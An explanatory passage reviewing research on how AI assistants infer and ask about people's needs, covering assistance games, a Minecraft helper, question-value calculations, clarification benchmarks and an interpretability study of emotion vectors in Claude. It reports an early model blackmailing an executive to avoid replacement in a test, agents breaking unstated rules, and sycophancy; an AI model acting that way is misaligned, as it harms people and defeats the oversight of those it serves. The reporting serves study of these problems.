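So the assistant should ask, assuming she will answer truthfully. With these numbers, asking is best whenever the probability that she wants the delivery is between 10% and 90%. Above 90%, asking helps too little to justify bothering her. If the assistant could learn the same thing by waiting a week to see whether she orders again, and the delay would inconvenience her less than the question, it should wait. The assistant also has to decide which question to ask.

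A machine that is unsure what people want but can't learn any more about it behaves much like one that is certain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that such a machine can average over the possibilities and treat the average as a fixed objective. The widow's assistant would then set up the delivery, because 2 is better than 0. Russell's case therefore depends on people continuing to supply evidence while the machine is in use.

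Researchers have derived other results from this framework. A machine that is uncertain about the value of something will generally leave it alone, so a robot tidying the widow's hall would have a reason not to throw out her husband's coats. A machine with no information about a person's preferences can still help by giving her more options. Under certain assumptions, an uncertain machine also has no reason to resist being switched off.

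The basic game leaves out much of what makes helping people difficult. It assumes that the person knows her own reward function, although Russell notes that later versions drop this assumption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that an efficient solution could have the person transmit that function to the machine, which would then use ordinary reinforcement learning, but the widow has no list of numbers to transmit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculated the best strategies as if someone could program both players, which they admit is impossible with a real person.

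### Testing an assistance game in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the machine has to plan for every possible preference as well as every possible action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation exponentially and removed the need to assume that the person was rational. But according to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier games still had fewer than 20 possible goals, whereas their own has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

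In their game, a version of Minecraft, a player and an assistant build a house together. Only the player can see the plan of the house. The space has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air. Every correct change to a block earns both of them a point, and every incorrect change loses them one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a simulated player using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The assistant had no access to the plan, so most of its early attempts lost points and it learned to build almost nothing. After a lot of tuning, it built about 7% of the house.

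Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates inferring the player's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible moves. A neural network uses the game so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of possible actions, then picks one with a high expected score. With the same simulated player, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158.

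The researchers then used a more realistic simulated player to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One predicted the player's next action and carried it out when its confidence was high, much as a code-completion tool does. The other had further training to imitate a skilled human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Built by the assistant | Player's actions |
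|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | – | 245 |
| Predicts the player | 89.8% | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 26.0% | 179 |

The researchers also tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, who each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with a skilled human assistant. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

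This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and act usefully on it without sharing anyone's feelings. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than RLHF. The researchers didn't test a full RLHF assistant, because they thought it would be hard to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The assistant could only move, place blocks, break them or wait, so it couldn't ask questions. The players also had an exact plan of what they wanted in front of them, which the widow doesn't have.

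The choice of simulated player mattered. One version, which used a form of noisy rationality, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. It also predicted people's next actions poorly, and assistants trained with it were among the worst. The version the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of real players and matched people's speed much better. The noisy-rationality formula is convenient, but a machine that relies on it alone may learn to help in ways that don't suit real people.

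An early attempt to improve PPO shows why the shared reward matters. The researchers rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks that it placed, and it became slightly more helpful. But they warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in a similar way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, a second would try to help over a whole conversation, and a third would know the task and judge whether the helper had completed it. This would reward the helper for asking good questions, and reward it less for fooling the simulated person, because the judge would still mark it down. The method could correct a fault in training on single replies. But the simulated person would have to resemble actual people, and imitating how people play Minecraft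 is probably much easier than imitating how a widow avoids talking about her grief.

### Inferences that people can correct

Most of these systems store what they infer about a person as numbers that she can't read, so she may discover a misunderstanding only when the system does something she dislikes. Some recent methods describe preferences in words instead. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) broke down the preferences of 45 Reddit communities into 19 named qualities, such as humour, formality and empathy. For example, the program could learn from votes that support groups favour empathetic comments, without having any empathy of its own. People can read these descriptions, but the method doesn't let them make corrections.

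In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) added a way to do that. They start from the problem that any two options differ in many ways at once. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that she likes small classes. A statistical model could just as easily fit her choice with a preference for names near the start of the alphabet.

To avoid such conclusions, the researchers have a language model list reasons someone might choose each option, then condense them into a few qualities, such as a film's emotional depth or the amount of action in it. They use a second model, which turns text into numbers, to locate each quality among the many features that distinguish the options. After each choice, the system shows the person what it would infer about her. In one version, she confirms or removes each inference. In the other, she can change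 it on a five-step scale, which for films runs from wanting to skip something to loving it.

The researchers tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Each person made 20 choices. The named qualities improved predictions of people's other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with the same number of random combinations of features. These gains came before anyone made corrections, which means much of the benefit came from the language model's general knowledge of why people choose things. This supports Russell's suggestion that a machine could learn about people in general from what they have written and then refine its picture of each person.

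Corrections helped less consistently. For dilemmas, they raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points when people confirmed or removed inferences, and by 2.3 when they used the scale. For films, the scale added 2.6 points, but confirming and removing brought no improvement. People still preferred the corrected descriptions of themselves to the uncorrected ones. So a person's agreement with a description isn't proof that it will predict what she does, since she may be describing the taste in films she would like to have.

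Corrections made the most difference when the system had seen only a few choices, so they could be useful to an assistant that has just met the widow. But Wojtowicz and colleagues have to specify the subject and supply example choices before the method can find the relevant qualities. An assistant set up to learn her tastes in food could show her its inference that she likes fish, and she could correct it. It would not cover her knees or her loneliness unless somebody had included them.

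## Asking people what they need, instead of imagining it

Most people believe they can understand someone better by imagining themselves in that person's position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective mistaking*, asked 336 people to predict the result of an experiment. One group would judge what another person thought or felt, and a second group would first try to imagine themselves in that person's position. About 68% expected the second group to be more accurate, and 16% expected it to be less accurate.

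Eyal and colleagues report 25 experiments of this kind. Participants tried to read emotions from photographs of eyes, faces and postures, to tell real smiles from fake ones, to spot lies, and to predict which jokes, films or activities a stranger or partner would enjoy. The researchers found that perspective taking did not consistently improve accuracy. When they pooled all the experiments, participants who had tried it were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

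The experiments suggest that making a special effort to imagine what somebody thinks or feels adds nothing. They don't show that imagination is useless, because the comparison groups were also trying to work out what somebody thought or felt. In some tests, perspective taking made people rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. People's own opinions can even be a good guide to someone else's. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that they agreed about everything.

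This is discouraging for designs in which a machine imagines itself in a person's place. A husband has a human body, human feelings and years of living with his wife, but trying harder to imagine her point of view doesn't seem to help him.

### Couples who guessed and couples who asked

In the last experiment, some participants could ask their partners questions. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. The examples Epley gives in *Be Mindwise* range from liking to pay in cash to wishing one had lived one's life differently.

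One group of predictors could use any strategy they liked. Another spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements, which the researchers call perspective getting. Some asked about all the statements, and others asked about only the even-numbered or only the odd-numbered ones. The partners answered aloud without giving numbers, so the predictors still had to remember each answer and turn it into a rating.

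| What the predictor did first | Correlation with partner's real opinions | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | .50 | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | .39 | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | .65 | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | .66 | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
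| Asked about every statement | .81 | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the partner's opinions, and 0 that they were unrelated. Asking about everything raised the correlation from .50 to .81. The drop to .39 after perspective taking could be due to chance (p = .061), but the increase in average error was statistically significant.

Unsurprisingly, people do better after hearing the answers, which Epley compares to asking a teacher for the answers just before a test. More surprisingly, the predictors barely noticed the difference. They rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and every group averaged between about 6.7 and 7.6, with no significant differences. Across the groups, they believed they had got nearly 14 answers exactly right, when they had got about six. If people who are guessing feel as sure as people who have asked,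 they will often fail to ask when they should.

The predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. On the rest, they did no better than the people who had asked nothing. This is partly because the researchers took the statements from a questionnaire designed so that knowing a person's opinion on one item is little help in predicting their opinion on the next. Many real needs are connected, so an assistant could learn more from one question than the experiment suggests. If the widow who wants her groceries delivered says that walking hurts, her assistant can guess that she may also have trouble with stairs and with getting to the bank. But it could tell little from that answer about whether she is lonely, and would have to ask about that separately.

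Epley also tells a story that shows why better guessing sometimes can't replace asking. An American officer in Afghanistan was promoting a phone line on which civilians could report Taliban fighters. Few people called. The officers assumed that civilians didn't know the number or didn't want to inform on anyone, and by the officer's estimate they spent $2 million on billboards and banners. When they finally talked to civilians, they learned that many had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the phone towers before coming into town. None of the officers had considered that explanation, so thinking harder about the ones they had considered wouldn't have helped.

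### How a machine can choose a question

The couples received a list of things to ask about, but an assistant has to choose its own questions. It could start by calculating how much each question is likely to teach it. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which it should reduce the assistant's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers:

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

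Researchers often measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. To calculate the uncertainty across several possibilities, you multiply each probability *p* by the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p* and add up the results.

Suppose the assistant estimates a 50% chance that the widow wants the delivery because walking hurts, a 30% chance that she is avoiding people, and a 20% chance that she is busy. Its uncertainty is 1.49 bits. It considers asking, "Has walking started to hurt?" If walking hurts, it estimates a 90% chance that she will say yes, because some people hide their pain. If she is avoiding people, the chance of a yes is 20%, because sore knees are an easy excuse. If she is busy, the chance is 10%, because she may have aches unrelated to the shopping.

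| Reason for the request | Probability before asking | Chance that she says yes | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking hurts | 50% | 90% | 85% | 11% |
| She is avoiding people | 30% | 20% | 11% | 51% |
| She is busy | 20% | 10% | 4% | 38% |

The overall chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 53%. A yes would leave 0.73 bits of uncertainty and a no would leave 1.37, for an average of 1.03. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.45 bits. If she were certain to say yes when walking hurt and no otherwise, the gain would be 1 bit, so the chance of a misleading answer reduces the expected gain by more than half.

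### What a question is worth to the person who answers it

Information helps the widow only if it could change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant can pursue only one of three plans: encourage her to see a doctor about her knees, help her find a neighbour to shop with, or arrange the delivery. Without asking, it should choose the doctor, which has a 50% chance of serving the right need. If it asks and she says yes, it should still choose the doctor, and the chance rises to 85%. If she says no, it should switch to the neighbour, which has a 51% chance. On average, asking gives the assistant a 0.53 × 0.85 + 0.47 × 0.51, or about 69%, chance of serving the right need.

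Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a general version of this calculation:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

If serving the right need is worth 10 points to the widow and serving the wrong one is worth nothing, the question raises the expected result from 5 points to 6.9, a gain of 1.9 points before subtracting the bother of answering. The assistant should ask if that bother amounts to 1 point, but not if it amounts to 3 because she is hurrying out of the door.

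The assistant should also not ask if no answer could change its plan. Suppose it already thinks there is a 90% chance that walking hurts, a 6% chance that she is avoiding people and a 4% chance that she is busy. Her answer would still give it about 0.18 bits of information. But even if she said no, sore knees would remain the most likely reason, so the assistant would do the same thing whatever she said, and asking would only bother her.

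One question can also be much more useful than another, even when both would resolve a real uncertainty. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful.

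Valuing questions one at a time can be misleading, because the answer to one may make another worth asking. Suppose the widow says that walking doesn't hurt. The assistant could then ask whether she is mainly short of time. If it expects a yes 90% of the time when she is busy, 20% when she is avoiding people and 10% when walking hurts, this second question would raise its chance of serving the right need from 51% to 75%. If she had said that walking does hurt, the second question wouldn't help, because sore knees would remain the best explanation whatever she answered.

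Now suppose we subtract 2 points for each question she has to answer. The first question alone isn't worth asking, because it gains 1.9 points. But if the assistant plans to ask the second question whenever she says no to the first, its chance of serving the right need rises to about 80%, and it will ask 1.47 questions on average. The expected result is 8.0 points minus 2.9, or 5.1, slightly better than the 5 points it gets without asking. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would not ask any questions.

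Like the inferences from the widow's walks, these calculations cover only the reasons the assistant has thought of. It could reserve some probability for "something else" and ask an open question, such as what has changed about going to the shop. But then it must be able to use almost any reply, which a system built around a fixed set of answers cannot do.

### Robots that ask people to compare

One well-studied kind of question has a fixed set of answers. A robot shows a person two ways of doing a task and asks which is better. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published an influential method for choosing the pairs, called maximum volume removal. It starts with a range of reward functions that the person might have and selects the comparison whose answer should rule out as much of that range as possible. Choosing each comparison takes computing time, so *Batch Active Preference-Based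 Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) introduced a way to prepare several at once.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a serious flaw in volume removal by proving that it gives the highest possible score to a comparison between two identical options. The method favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, and nobody can predict which of two identical things a person will choose. It had worked in practice because the search for a question usually settled on something other than this top-scoring comparison.

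Volume removal could still produce questions that were very hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that needs to know how fast to move when it picks up plates. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, a robot using volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, speeds that few people could tell apart.

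Choosing questions by expected information gain avoids this problem. Bıyık and colleagues show that the same quantity can be written in another way:

expected information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty about the answer

The second term is how unpredictable the answer would be even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted. For the question about the widow's walking, the first term is almost 1 bit and the second is about 0.54, so the gain is again about 0.45 bits. If the assistant asked whether the van should come at 10:00 or 10:01, it might have no idea what she would say, but she would be choosing at random too, so the gain would be 1 − 1 = 0. A program that looks for informative questions will therefore also tend to choose ones that people find easy to answer, without needing a separate rule to do so.

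The researchers compared the two methods in simulations of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into baskets. They used 100 randomly generated reward functions, and the robot learned faster with information gain in every task. They also tested real people, 15 on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each method and mixed at random. Participants found the questions chosen for information gain significantly easier in all three tasks. For driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage and notes that information gain prevented wrong answers especially in the early questions, when a mistake slows learning most.

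Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the robot should stop asking questions. For each possible question, it subtracts a penalty for asking from the information it expects to gain, and it stops when the result is negative for every question. They prove that this rule is optimal even though it looks only one question ahead. Looking one question ahead went wrong in the widow's case because her first answer can make the second question much more useful. Bıyık and colleagues measure bits of information rather than usefulness, and in their model the robot never learns more from a question after asking others than it would have learned from that question alone.

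Their proof also shows that if the program picks the most informative question each time, without planning ahead, it will learn at least 63% as much as it would from the best possible sequence of the same length. If it asks three times as many questions as that best sequence contains, it will learn at least 95% as much. This assumes that the program chooses from a fixed set of questions and correctly calculates how much it would learn from each.

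*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) argues that a robot that also has demonstrations to learn from should take them into account before it chooses any comparisons.

However, all these robots could learn only about features the researchers had chosen. If the noise of the motor bothered a person most, and noise wasn't one of the features, no comparison would be designed to reveal it.

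### Language models that interview people

A language model can ask about anything it can put into words, including the noise of a motor. In "Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues proposed that models use this ability to interview their users. "Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models" (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal, known as GATE, as a framework in which a model works out what a person wants through free-form conversation.

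STaR-GATE, which Andukuri and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to ask better questions. The model holds practice conversations with simulated users. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, the method then selects the conversations that make a particular final response most likely. That response comes from an "oracle", a model given the information the questioner lacks. The method therefore favours questions that lead towards the answer a fully informed assistant would have given.

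Pranav M R and colleagues also describe work by Zhang and colleagues that compares questions by what happens after the assistant asks them. The method simulates several users who mean different things by the same ambiguous request, and rates highest the question that best helps the assistant give each user what they meant. This addresses Laidlaw and colleagues' criticism that rating single replies discourages assistants from asking questions.

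Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained a model to ask people about their taste in films. They started with profiles that a language model had written from people's ratings on the website MovieLens. A typical profile listed favourite genres, directors and kinds of humour. They removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific, and had a language model write a question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, on these steps in reverse. It learned to ask for the next piece missing from a profile, starting with broad questions about genre and moving on to details such as special effects.

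In the test, the model began with an empty profile and could ask a simulated user up to ten questions. The researchers compared the profile it built with the user's original profile, using ROUGE, a score that measures how much of the wording two texts share. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68, a large improvement. However, every user was another language model answering from a profile. Real people forget films they loved, and some would lose patience before the tenth question. A high score also shows only that the model recovered what was in the profile, not that anybody got a better recommendation.

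Pranav M R and colleagues went further and tested their model on people. To train it, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. Their assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, had to recover the missing details by questioning a simulated user who answered only what it asked. It held 32 practice conversations for each request and was rewarded for the share of missing details in its final description, so it became more likely to ask the questions from its more successful conversations.

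When the models could ask one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask any questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training had made the model much better at asking questions without improving its guesses.

The researchers then recruited 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a picture, wrote a request for a copy of it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Each participant worked with both the trained and the untrained model. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained model's results were closer to the original picture. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the questions improved the written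 description's score by 0.035 with the trained model and 0.018 with the untrained one.

Those are small improvements, and the trained model's questions weren't necessarily easier to answer. They were about 21 words longer, people wrote longer answers to them, and each round involved 267 words of conversation rather than 195. Rounds still took less time on average, 440 seconds compared with 534. People may have spent less of that time waiting, because the trained model generated only about half as much text, counting the reasoning that users don't see. The researchers suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had already said what mattered. People could also have tired of the long questions, but that wouldn't explain why the pictures came out better.

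The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the researchers let it choose how many to ask simulated users, it usually asked too few, and the share of hidden details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. They also tried training it with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment, hoping it would learn to ask its most valuable questions first, but this brought no clear advantage.

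Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied vague requests for software changes, which often leave out how the program should behave or what system it runs on. A model sent questions to a simulated user before starting work. Beyond a certain point, further questions often failed to improve the results or made them worse, while requiring more effort from the user. The study also examined whether users can answer the questions, which matters because a person asking for help with software may not know what system it runs on.

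In the picture experiment, people could answer almost any question because the picture stayed in front of them. The widow has nothing like that to consult about her own life. She may not know why she has stopped wanting to go out, and how the assistant asks could influence her answer.

### How often current models ask

A model that can ask good questions when researchers tell it to may still not ask any when a person simply gives it a task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory or producing a report from an access log. They wrote one complete version of each task and six defective ones, in which the goal, the background information or the rules about what the agent could do were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the software that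 gives a model its tools and information and lets it act).

In three of the harnesses, the models asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with defective instructions, compared with 26.6% in the fourth. The choice of harness mattered more than the choice of model, which suggests that developers could get existing models to ask more often without retraining them.

The agents didn't always need to ask, because they could sometimes find missing information by searching the files. But the models succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions and only 12.5% of runs with the goal missing. Nobody answered the questions they did ask, so Huang and colleagues could only estimate how much answers would have helped. For each run in which a model had asked a question, they substituted the same model's average result on the complete version of the instructions. This raised the estimated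 success rate with a missing goal to 36.6%. That is probably too high, because it assumes every answer would have given the agent everything it needed.

Missing rules caused a different problem. Suppose the full instructions tell an agent not to open certain private files, and the defective version omits this rule. The agents finished 77.5% of such tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they broke at least one unstated rule every time they finished. Answers to their questions would have raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%, because they hardly ever asked about rules. Counting this as failure is somewhat harsh, since nobody had told them the rules, but people often omit such rules because they seem too obvious to mention. An agent can tell when it hasn't been given a goal, but if the goal is clear, it may see no reason to ask about rules.

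Models also differ in whether and when they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for questioning the user and ran each through 100 incomplete office tasks at a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Developers have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude asked its first 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

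Training can produce much higher rates. The system in *CLEAT* (2026) learned when to clarify, and asked before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3. A system that questioned every instruction would score 100% on that measure but be exhausting to use, so the researchers also checked whether their system answered clear instructions without asking. Across vague and clear instructions, it made the right decision 83.95% of the time, the best result among the methods compared.

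Even that success may not carry over to the widow's request. In most of these tests, a researcher has made part of a complete task unclear, and the model has to find that part. Her request, "Please arrange a weekly grocery delivery," may be missing only a day and a shopping list, and an assistant trained on these tests would probably ask for both. It would have no particular reason to ask why she wanted the delivery, unless its training had also rewarded it for finding needs that people leave out of their requests.

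## What researchers find inside current language models

Researchers can now partly observe what happens inside a model as it processes a user's message, which gives them evidence about empathy that doesn't depend on how warm the reply sounds. The most extensive study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same model because Anthropic doesn't release the model's internal numbers.

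### How to find an emotion in a model

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word itself or a direct synonym. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activations of its internal units. They averaged these over each story, starting at the fiftieth word or word fragment, by which point the emotion should be clear. A subtraction then gave them a vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion:

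emotion vector = average activations for that emotion − average activations for all 171 emotions

For example, if a unit averages 0.9 in the stories about sadness and 0.4 across all the stories, its entry in the "sad" vector is 0.5. The researchers also removed the main patterns in unemotional conversations from the vectors. They could then measure how active an emotion vector was at any point in a new text by comparing the vector with the model's activations there.

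Steering tests whether a vector affects what the model does. The researchers add the vector to the activations while the model is working:

steered activations = normal activations + strength × typical size of activations × direction of the vector

At a strength of 0.05, the push is 5% as large as the model's usual activations. A negative strength pushes the model away from the emotion. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned its company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering with "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering with "calm" reduced it to zero.

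Because the vectors change behaviour in roughly the way the emotions would change a person's, Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has functional emotions, but they stress that this doesn't mean it feels anything. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

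### What the model makes of a user's feelings

In one experiment, a user writes that she feels great, has just taken Tylenol and would like help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. The "terrified" vector was more active with the higher dose, especially just before the reply. The difference appeared only in the model's later layers, after it had combined the number with the rest of the message.

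This is good evidence that the model recognises a danger the user hasn't noticed. Its reaction is closer to what you might feel if a friend cheerfully told you she had taken the whole packet. It can't be affective empathy, because the user isn't terrified. But the vector might only represent that the situation is frightening, as it would for a scene in a novel, without any tendency to protect the user.

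The researchers also found a separate set of vectors in the model that become active when the context implies an emotion the speaker doesn't show, as when someone says "it's okay" in a situation that would make most people angry. These vectors could help an assistant notice that a patient who says she is "managing" may not be.

The researchers next compared activations at the end of a user's message with those just before the first word of the reply. They used eight messages that called for a reply in a different tone from the user's. One user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and another was sure that weeks of sharp chest pains were nothing to worry about. The two sets of activations had a correlation of only 0.11. The activations just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's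 message.

Claude began its reply to the excited investor by saying it was concerned. If it had simply caught the user's emotion, the reply should have sounded excited too. The low correlation therefore counts against emotional contagion in these cases, but it is partly a result of how the researchers chose the messages. In most of their other examples, such as a user whose dog had died that morning, the user's emotion and the expected tone of the reply were similar, so the same comparison would probably have given a higher correlation.

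The "loving" vector rose substantially before the reply in all eight conversations. In another example from Anthropic, it became active before and during Claude's reply to a user who wrote, "Everything is just terrible right now." This is probably the closest thing in the study to a sign of empathic concern. But the vector also rose for a user complaining about a boring sales report and for one who had just learned that 3,000-year-old honey is still edible, and neither needed much care. Because it rose for all eight users, it looks more like part of the assistant's usual manner than a response to a particular person's need. It would be better evidence of concern if it rose further when a person was in more trouble, as the "terrified" vector did with the larger dose.

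The model's choices are also difficult to interpret. When the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities, comforting someone who was struggling ranked sixth out of 64, but training to be helpful could easily explain that. When they steered the model toward "blissful" while it read about defrauding elderly people of their savings, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". The positive emotions that influence the model's preferences can evidently be directed at things that hurt people.

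### Whether the model shares the user's feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude represents two speakers' emotions at once. They had a model write conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. They then extracted separate vectors for the person's emotion and the assistant's, first while the person was speaking and then while the assistant was.

The vectors for the speaker's fear were very similar whether the speaker was the person or the assistant. The vectors for the listener's fear also resembled each other. But the vectors for the speaker's fear were almost unrelated to those for the listener's. The same pattern appeared when the researchers called the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model seems to separate the current speaker's emotions from the listener's, rather than keeping one set of emotions for itself and another for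 its users.

Claude therefore represents its own fear and a user's fear in the same way when each of them is speaking, but while it is replying to a frightened user, it represents her fear separately from any fear of its own. Only this separation is very informative about affective empathy. A system can use the same representation for two people's fear without being afraid with either of them, just as a person can use the word "afraid" about themselves and others without sharing the others' fear.

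The researchers then steered the model with both kinds of vector as it answered a plain greeting.

| Emotion | Steered as the assistant's own | Steered as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Didn't know what to do and asked for help | Told the user, "You're safe" |
| Nervous | Wasn't sure whether to say anything | Told the user not to worry and offered help |
| Angry | Repeated a garbled taunt | Apologised |

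Some of the other replies made no sense. When the researchers steered towards a surprised user, for example, the model welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. But where the method worked, the vector for the user's emotion made the model respond to that emotion rather than imitate it. This is a reason for caution about self-other overlap training, which makes a model's representations of itself and others more alike. If the training merged these two vectors, a frightened user might get a frightened reply.

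The vectors for a listener's emotion also somewhat resemble those for other emotions in the speaker. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. The vector for an angry listener was closest to "sorry" (0.36) and "guilty" (0.34) in the speaker. The vector for a frightened listener was closest to "valiant" (0.27), but it also resembled "trapped" and "afraid" (both about 0.21). The researchers think these last two may be a trace of emotional contagion, though if so, it is a weak one. The reactions aren't always kind, since the closest emotions for a nervous listener were "impatient" and "grumpy".

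If the model generally shared the other person's feelings, the two speakers' emotions should tend to match in pleasantness and intensity. The researchers found almost no relationship for pleasantness (a correlation of 0.07) and a negative one for intensity (−0.47). When the listener was very agitated, the speaker tended to be calmer, as a helpline volunteer might be with a shouting caller. Claude wrote the conversations, so this could partly reflect Claude's assumptions about how conversations should go. Still, the evidence better fits a model that recognises an emotion and works out a suitable response than one that shares the emotion.

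### Emotions that don't last

Claude's emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a furious man, the "angry" vector may be active during his speech and fade when the story ends. By contrast, a woman who gets terrible news usually stays sad even while she reads something funny.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a program to identify a character's emotion from the model's activations, including in conversations where the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they tried it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned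 quirks of the conversations it was trained on, and they found no clear evidence that the assistant has a persistent emotional state.

Such a state could exist in a form their methods can't detect. The model may also not need one, because it can look back at earlier parts of a conversation when they become relevant. The researchers gave the model two versions of a message about an anniversary party that differed only in whether the couple's marriage had been going well or badly. Some of the resulting difference inside the model persisted while it read the identical description of the party, and the difference became large just before the reply.

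Within one conversation, looking back at earlier messages may work almost as well as staying worried. If the widow mentions her husband's death and then asks for a soup recipe, the assistant could ignore the death while listing the ingredients and still consider it when she asks how many portions to make. But a friend's worry might also make the friend ring her on Thursday, without any message to prompt the call.

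### When warmth turns into flattery

The researchers also looked at sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In one example, a user believed their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was very active while Claude said the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern. It became less active when Claude explained that brains are very good at finding patterns.

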